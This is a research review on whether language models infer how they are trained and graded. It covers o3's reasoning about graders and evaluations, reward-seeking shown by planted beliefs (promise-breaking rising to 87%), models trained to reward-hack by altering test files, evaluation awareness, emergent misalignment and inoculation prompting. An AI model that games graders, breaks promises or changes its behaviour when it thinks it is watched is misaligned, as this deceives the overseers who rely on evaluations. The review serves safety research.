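A solver that deliberately failed problems in order to steer its training would need some idea of how its results affect that training. Researchers have found signs that language models form ideas about how they are trained, but nearly all the evidence concerns the grading policy, which scores answers. This evidence doesn't show whether models also work out the selection policy, which decides what problems they get.

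### Learning which source to trust

An early finding, first released in 2023, was about how far a model relies on a source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, training it further on a smaller set of texts. The texts covered 4,000 famous people, most of whom appeared under made-up aliases.

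Some texts were questions with answers (for instance, that "xyz" was a queen), and others were definitions (for instance, that "xyz" meant Cleopatra). Each definition started with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about an alias better if the definition had the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. The second stage did not reward this difference, and the tags had no meaning beyond what the model had learned in the first. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

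In another version, one tag usually marked true definitions and the other usually marked false ones. If the pattern was strong enough, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable tag.

A literal learner would have treated all the definitions alike, whereas this model had learned to weight them by their apparent source. But when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before. Distrust of the unreliable source could explain why the model did worse with that source's tag, but not why it also did worse with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

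Researchers have since used training documents to give models specific beliefs, including beliefs about grading. Marks and others (2025) trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved in line with those preferences (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

### Reasoning about the grader during training

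Models also develop ideas about grading without such documents. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied this in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It compared checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training.

An automated monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and flagged metagaming in two kinds of test. Alignment evaluations put the model in a situation where it might deceive someone or break a rule, and capability evaluations gave it hard engineering tasks.

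The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment evaluations, although this training had included no such tests. The share stayed at zero in the capability evaluations, so the model had not started writing this in every kind of evaluation. Metagaming in the broader sense, which includes guessing what a grader will check, increased in both.

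In a test where the model could falsify regulatory logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly.

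More metagaming did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. In a test where the model was asked to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started.

The researchers also saw almost no metagaming in some settings. In a forum discussion of the work, *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, one of them lists very simple coding tasks and open-ended chat questions about AI research. Another such setting was a set of about 100 tasks in which the user explicitly permitted something that might look alarming. The model reasoned extensively about oversight in only one of these, which asked it to write a realistic phishing email for a training course. The researcher suggests informally that a model trained on many graded tasks usually just follows instructions,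 and reasons about the grader when it is unclear what counts as success.

### What changed after later training

OpenAI trained the model further, including for safety, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Software task that can't be completed | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
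| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Regulatory logs that the model could falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the logs has two possible explanations, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell apart. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

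Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies to the public. The rates come from different models and use different units (conversations and replies), so they don't show that either product does it more. They also leave out any reasoning about graders that the models didn't write down.

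### Is it just careful reading?

A critic of this research objects that much of what it calls metagaming is ordinary inference about an odd prompt. A language model receives only text, and to respond well it has to infer who probably wrote it and what they want. Whether grading lies "outside the story" depends on what the writer intended, which the model can't see. The writer may well want the model to consider how they will judge the result.

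In one of the published transcripts, the model saw a benchmark question and had to say whether it was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". Answering that seems to require thinking about who wrote the benchmark question and why.

One author replied that the definition is loose and could be improved, but that it still describes something real. In many other transcripts, the model reasons about monitors and rewards even though the task mentions neither. In the survey test, for example, it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." The author also pointed out that the original post doesn't treat such reasoning as misaligned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that metagaming causes no harm in itself, and they found no instances of the model taking on a malicious persona.

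The reply shows that some cases do belong in the category, but the objection still limits what we can conclude from these rates. A model can reason about a grader to understand a request, and then do what the user wants. To find out whether a model puts the grader first, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

### Changing what a model believes

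Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI that includes Schoen and Nitishinskaya, built such cases. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, gives an extreme example. When a user asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, a late checkpoint of o3 answered 4.

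A single transcript like this can't show how common the behaviour is, and counting similar transcripts has two weaknesses. First, a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. In the team's tests of two o3 checkpoints, the models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Second, a model can write about the grader at length and then act for some other reason.

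Changing what the model believes about its grader avoids both problems. If the model's behaviour changes with the belief, the belief affects what it does, whether or not it mentions the grader. The test for the radiology trainees relied on the same logic. A model that has only learned a fixed trick, such as always skipping difficult software tests, should keep using it whatever it believes about the grader.

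Researchers can describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the description or might suspect a test. When the researchers tried this, one model appeared loyal to users, but it had decided to side with them because it thought graders would reward that.

They therefore put the beliefs into the model by training:

1. They described a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards one style of code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
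2. A language model turned this description into articles, memos, papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party.
3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

The style choices had no right answer. One was whether to build a list in a single expression (a comprehension) or step by step in a loop. Another was whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

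The experiments include an opposing party because a model may assume that everyone wants the same thing. Early on, the team described only one party's preference at a time. When a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions. Likewise, unless the user's and grader's preferences conflict, a model that adopts the grader's style may be trying to please the user.

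### The grader gap

Let $f$ be a style, such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its opposite. $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other party. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses $f$ after learning that the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers $\neg f$. The grader gap is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of tasks and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in favour of the grader. If the model followed users instead, the figures might be 40% and 70%, for a gap of −30. A model that generally uses comprehensions, regardless of the copy, might use them in 70% of tasks in both, for a gap of zero.

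Percentage points can understate a change when a style is already very common or very rare. For averages over several styles, the researchers therefore use the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the gap. A rise from 46% to 55% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points. In log-odds, the first is 0.36 and the second is 2.40, because the second cuts the number of exceptions to a tenth.

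### The trend over training

The team applied this method to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. They used three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. The six possible pairs of parties, combined with the three styles and both directions, gave 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. The team tested each model on 14 sets of coding tasks.

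On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, so training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better. The comparison with other parties doesn't fully rule this out, because better absorption could strengthen an existing preference for the grader while leaving the model indifferent between the others. The researchers separately examined this and several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

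The increase was clear in short Python tasks and in one test about keeping promises, but results were mixed in two other sets of tasks, possibly because the models recalled the documents less often there. All of these results come from a single training run of a model that is now old. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that written metagaming also increased during more recent runs, but nobody has yet published the belief experiment for those runs.

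### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers then tested something more important than coding style, which was whether the model would keep a promise. In a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

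| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted. It broke its promise when it believed the leadership wanted honesty, and mostly kept it when it believed they wanted the task finished. The documents had not taught it to break promises, since it did so about as often before reading them as in the 87% condition. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

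In the test with regulatory logs, the gap was likewise small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. But the documents described situations much like the promise task, in which some constraint stands in the way of finishing, so the effect could be weaker in situations that look less familiar. OpenAI had also not yet trained these checkpoints for safety, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the released o3 breaks promises.

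### Testing the method on models with known aims

To check that the gap measures what it should, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. In the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model also leaned that way, and the researchers think they trained this version less thoroughly than the other two.

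A more independent check used two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack by altering the test files to pass coding tests instead of solving the problem. The table shows the average gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions in short Python tasks.

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

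The documents never mentioned altering test files, so a narrow habit of altering them wouldn't explain why these models also followed the grader's preference for how to build lists. They seem to have acquired a broader tendency to please the grader. Redwood's impression had been that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which matches the relative sizes of the two models' changes.

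A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero could mean that the model doesn't put the grader first or that the training failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might also detect that their beliefs have been altered.

The critic of the idea of metagaming accepts that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants. But the critic argues that many annoying behaviours in everyday use, such as stock phrases, are reflexes left over from training, because they persist even when the user gives the model good reason to stop. The same model can do both, representing a policy in the first case and following a habit in the second.

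### Can models recognise an evaluation?

A model that acts on beliefs about its grader may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading, so it is important to know whether models can tell an evaluation from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale used for the detectors of gaming in tutoring software, where guessing scores 0.5. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did best in its family. The ratings also partly reflected something unrelated to testing, namely which model had written the transcript. All the judges tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model had written the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations.

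Open models do less well. In Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best of 37 scored 0.71 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.82 for people. Many of these models seem to have relied on the format of the prompt. When the researchers used prompts from real use that looked like benchmark questions, and benchmark questions that looked like real use, the best score fell to 0.62 and some models that had done fairly well dropped to chance.

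Both studies asked the models outright. Without being asked, models may recognise an evaluation and not mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish evaluations from real conversations, with scores above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed. Models were hardly more likely to mention an evaluation when their internal activity most strongly indicated one.

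### Does recognising an evaluation change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed, and some of the measured effects are small. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, some with an added sentence about the situation. When the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. When it instead described the situation as real, compliance fell to 12.2%. The models may have been reacting to any hint that the answer mattered, rather than to the grader in particular. Across all the models and wordings, only 21 of 140 effects were statistically significant.

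Other researchers have edited models' reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites an earlier study by Schoen and others, in which similar edits did change how often a model acted covertly.

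The studies used different models and tests, which may explain the disagreement. If a model can represent an evaluation internally without mentioning it, the model may still recognize the evaluation after the mention is edited out of its written reasoning. Deckenbach and others, cited in the same paper, found that training a model on knowledge about evaluations may make it act more safely even if it never writes that it is in one.

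### No direct test of item selection

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a language model infers how someone chose its training problems. The experiments above concern what a grader rewards, whether a source is reliable, or whether a conversation is a test. A model could know exactly what its grader rewards without knowing that some adaptive samplers respond to a failed problem by giving it more problems like that one.

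Ouyang and Frank's teacher-aware program draws conclusions from the choice of examples, but it isn't a language model, and the researchers built the inference into it. The o3 test in which a high score blocked deployment is more relevant to whether models fail on purpose, but o3 learned of that consequence from the test materials and didn't have to infer it from experience.

It is also harder for a language model in training to work out a selection policy than it is for a student, because a student remembers the last exercise, while a model typically sees each problem on its own. The model would have to learn the policy gradually, through updates to its parameters over many separate problems, or from documents about how developers train models. The experiment with reliable and unreliable tags shows that a model can learn a simple pattern across separate texts, but a rule that depends on the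 model's own past success would be much harder to learn.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test part of this. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents implying that failed problems come back more often, and another on documents implying that the training system drops them. Both copies would get the same problems and the same grading. If one copy failed more of the problems that the original model could solve, its beliefs about how problems are selected would be affecting its answers. To find out whether models form such beliefs unaided, researchers would have to train copies under different selection policies without describing either, and then test whether each copy could identify its own policy.

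## Telling a model why it is shown the data

Developers can also give a model a reason for its training data instead of leaving it to infer one. The reason can change what the model learns, even when the answers in the data stay the same.

An early case comes from a control condition in a 2025 experiment by Betley and others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and retest it in *Conditional misalignment*. The original researchers fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When asked questions unrelated to code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior beyond the training task emergent misalignment.

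In the control condition, the assistant gave the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and others suggested that security holes look malicious when they are unexplained, but not when they are part of teaching material. A child likewise draws different conclusions from the same squeak depending on why an adult produced it.

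The stated reason did not fully protect GPT-4.1 from misalignment. After Dubiński and colleagues trained it on the classroom data, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they added text about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 0.3%.

Many models also have little emergent misalignment to prevent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, consistently developed it after training on insecure code.

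### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting turns the idea behind the classroom condition into a general method for flawed data that would be hard to fix. Anthropic explains in a summary of one project that better oversight could prevent models from learning bad behaviour, but it can be difficult or expensive.

The method has four steps:

1. The developer identifies a trait in the training data that the model should not pick up, and writes a short instruction asking for it.
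2. The developer adds this instruction to the training records, leaving the questions and answers unchanged.
3. The model trains on the modified records as usual.
4. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with school mathematics problems. In one record, the question is how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer explains in Spanish, entirely in capital letters, that the total is 72. Inoculation adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the question and leaves the rest of the record unchanged.

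GPT-4.1 was trained on answers written only in capitalised Spanish, with an instruction asking for Spanish. On new questions, it almost never answered in Spanish but often wrote in capitalised English. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

Tan and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After training with the Spanish instruction, it answered in English in capitals 35% of the time under one neutral test instruction and 75% under another. After training with the instruction for capitals, it answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time under both test instructions.

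They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets. These contained insecure code, minor cheating on tasks, and odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence almost eliminated the broad misalignment that each dataset otherwise caused. The models still wrote insecure code, cheated or expressed odd tastes, because the sentence targeted malice in general. The method also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, which were less misaligned than GPT-4.1 when trained without the sentence.

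### Models that learned to cheat in production training

Anthropic has tested inoculation prompting in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its own products (MacDiarmid and others, 2025, summarised by Dubiński and colleagues). Models that learned to cheat on tasks for reward also became misaligned in other ways. Inoculation prompting, for instance telling a model during training that such cheating is allowed, reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

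The 75–90% figure refers to the wider misalignment, not to how often the models still cheated. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training answers, so the instruction also affects what it tries. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that an instruction permitting cheating can therefore lead the model to explore more ways to cheat.

Ordinary safety training was less thorough in the Anthropic study, removing the misalignment from chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

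### Does the model infer a reason?

One explanation is that the instruction changes what the model infers from the data. If a user wants insecure code for a class, that purpose explains the answers, so the model doesn't need to become malicious to fit them. MacDiarmid and others similarly propose that the model has learned from earlier text to associate cheating with being a bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

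The meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about subtle errors in code reduced emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention the errors did not. In another experiment, the instruction "You are Alice" inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against speaking German only when they had first taught the model that a character called Alice speaks German.

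But an instruction can affect what a model learns without giving it a believable reason for being shown the data. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on number sequences from a model with a hidden preference for owls, which raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal from 10% to 25%. An instruction to hate owls prevented this increase, even though hating owls is a poor explanation for data that teaches a preference for them. An instruction to love birds did not prevent it.

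In the forum discussion *Inoculation prompting*, a member of another project says the team began with a theory about keeping instructions consistent with behaviour. This researcher now thinks the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the examples in the training data, so that training does not strengthen the bad behaviour.

The classroom condition is inconclusive because asking for insecure code both gives an innocent reason for the code and makes the code a more likely answer. A better test would compare two reasons that make the code equally likely but imply different motives.

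### Does the instruction leave less to learn?

A language model learns from the gap between its predictions and the training text. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the correct next word, and $z$ the score it computes for that word before converting scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, $\ell = -\ln p$, training pushes the score up in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = 1-p.$$

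If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The instruction already produces most of the behaviour, so training changes the model less.

This account predicts that instructions that elicit the trait more strongly will inoculate better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction elicited the trait and how well it inoculated, across four settings. But three instructions that made a model very sycophantic didn't inoculate it well.

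Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, examined the training signal directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on answers full of malicious advice and compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. The vector is the difference between the model's average activity on "evil" and "not evil" answers:

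$$v = \bar h_{\text{evil}} - \bar h_{\text{not evil}}.$$

They also used $v$ to measure the direction of training. If $h$ is the model's internal activity, then

$$C = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h},\, v\right)$$

is positive when the training signal pushes the activity towards "evil" and negative when it pushes the other way. The table shows both measures at the start of training, and how evil another model judged the final answers to be on a scale from 0 to 100.

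| Added during training | Loss | Push towards "evil", $C$ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Neutral instructions | 3.831 | 0.0145 | About 87 |
| Instructions to be evil | 3.358 | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Steering vector | 3.968 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The instructions to be evil lowered the loss by 0.345, so each piece of the training text became about 41% more probable on average. They also brought the push towards "evil" close to zero. Both results fit the idea that the instructions leave the model less to learn.

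The researchers then forced the push away from "evil" during a shorter training run, which cut the final score from 90.0 to 0.5. The direction of the push can therefore affect what the model learns. But removing the push along $v$ hardly changed the result, with or without inoculation, so the small shift that inoculation causes along $v$ can't explain why inoculation works. Preventative steering also protected the model while raising the loss, so protection doesn't require a lower loss.

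The two methods differ most when a model already has the trait. In a strongly "evil" model, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation prompting lowered it by only 0.7. Inoculation is much better at stopping a model from learning a trait than at removing one.

### Does the instruction become a trigger?

A model might also learn the unwanted trait in full but show it only when it sees the training instruction. Removing the instruction would then hide the trait, and any fixed sentence might work as the instruction, whatever it meant.

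Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by repeating seven earlier setups with relatively weak models. In a few experiments, an irrelevant sentence, such as one about honey never spoiling, suppressed traits as effectively as a real inoculation did. Fixed inoculation instructions often suppressed the wanted trait too. When they rephrased the instruction in thousands of ways, the wanted trait usually recovered, but in most setups so did the unwanted one.

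The results varied widely. Irrelevant sentences partly suppressed emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, but in the test with Spanish and capitals they made both traits more common on new questions. Riché and Warncke conclude that a trigger explains part of the effect in some experiments, and that relevant instructions also have their own effect.

Grant and colleagues found less support for triggers. Random sentences left 97% of the "evil" trait in place. However, most of the trait that had survived inoculation disappeared when they also changed the standing instruction used in testing, so the trait was partly tied to the training context.

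These explanations are compatible. An instruction can elicit a trait because of how the model interprets it, leave less of the trait to learn, and become a trigger for whatever the model does learn. The evidence that a relevant instruction reduces what is left to learn is stronger than the evidence that the model reasons about why someone chose the data.

### Traits that return

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, then tested it with other instructions. Harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", also brought back misalignment. These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

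The triggers can be hard to predict. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. Models trained on this data identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had the same format as those 90 examples. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven then identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But putting the instruction back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many answers.

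Anthropic's training may be less prone to this because its models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features helped in small experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions and then tested it with the original instruction. It gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when the training answers were its own and 21.6% of the time when they came from another model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

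The researchers also suggest that cheating on a task is less closely associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona, and so easier to explain away. But MacDiarmid and others measured the 75–90% reduction without the training instruction, so it doesn't show what behavior a related instruction might bring back. Their result is the only one here from production training. Tan and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues also used large commercial models, but fine-tuned them on small, artificial datasets.

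### Choosing the instruction

Small changes in wording can affect how well an instruction works. In Tan and colleagues' tests with insecure code, instructions containing the word "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" worked less well.

In experiments by Grant and colleagues, a single inoculation instruction suppressed sycophancy more than drawing from three did, but single instructions also blocked harmless traits. Qwen2.5-7B trained on sycophantic answers had a sycophancy score of 94.1. A single instruction lowered this to 5.6 on average, while drawing from three lowered it only to 41.1. When the researchers wrote the "evil" answers in capitals, a model trained without an inoculation instruction wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. Three instructions reduced this to 54.8%, and a single one prevented the model from learning the trait.

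The developer also has to know which trait to ask for, and the model has to be able to show it on request. Wichers and colleagues found no instruction that made a base model cheat on programming tasks, probably because the model had not been trained to follow instructions. Suppressing a trait may not be enough. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim about a mathematics problem.

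Keeping a few clean examples outside the inoculation can reduce some of these problems. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In their data, 5% of the examples were clean, meaning they showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The researchers repeated these until they made up 25% of the examples used in training, and paired them with varied ordinary instructions. All the other examples carried the inoculation instruction.

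In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary instructions than with standard inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. Mislabelling examples of the unwanted trait as clean greatly increased that trait, but inoculating some clean examples by mistake did little harm.

### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They first train this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and train a second adapter on data that contains both traits. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

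An inoculation adapter can work for abilities that no instruction would elicit. In one test, the training answers were in French enciphered by shifting the first letter of each word by seven places, the next by eight, and so on, so "oui" became "vcr". The models never saw an ordinary French word in this training. With the adapter, they learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting did not stop them from learning the cipher.

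In all three tests with traits that were hard to elicit, adapters were among the best methods and inoculation prompting was among the worst. Across nine setups with models of up to 70 billion parameters, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learn when to weaken the adapter kept more of the wanted traits. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better adapters are overall, but the basic version produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers.

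An adapter contains the trait but no explanation of why the model is shown the data. Its success therefore supports the idea that inoculation works by leaving the model less to learn, at least in this kind of training.

### Teaching the reason beforehand

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, took almost the opposite approach by teaching a 120-billion-parameter model the reason in advance. They invented a word for a "quarantine" mode and trained the model on documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in this mode, for research purposes, but normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice while telling it that it was in quarantine mode, and tested it without the invented word.

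The model trained on the documents gave risky advice in 21% of answers and showed wider misalignment in 17%. For a model with the same fine-tuning instructions but without the documents, the rates were 49% and 41%. The documents had therefore given the word a meaning that affected later training. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and wider misalignment about as much.

Part of the effect may not depend on the reason the model is given. Documents about a mode unrelated to safety, such as one in which the model relates everything to baking, also reduced misalignment, though by less.

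The method's effect also varied with the size of the model and the amount of quarantine text. It had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced wider misalignment but hardly changed the rate of risky advice. Increasing the quarantine documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) made the results worse for the 120-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the examples of bad behaviour began to outweigh the statement that it belonged only in quarantine.

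In reinforcement learning experiments that rewarded only risky advice, quarantine training prevented wider misalignment in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better.

The invented word was supposed to keep the bad behaviour separate from anything a user might type, but ordinary words with a similar meaning brought much of it back:

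| Mode named in the test instruction | Risky advice | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |

When its instructions contained the ordinary word "quarantine", the model gave risky advice about as often as a model that had never seen the documents. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four instructions had produced almost no misalignment.
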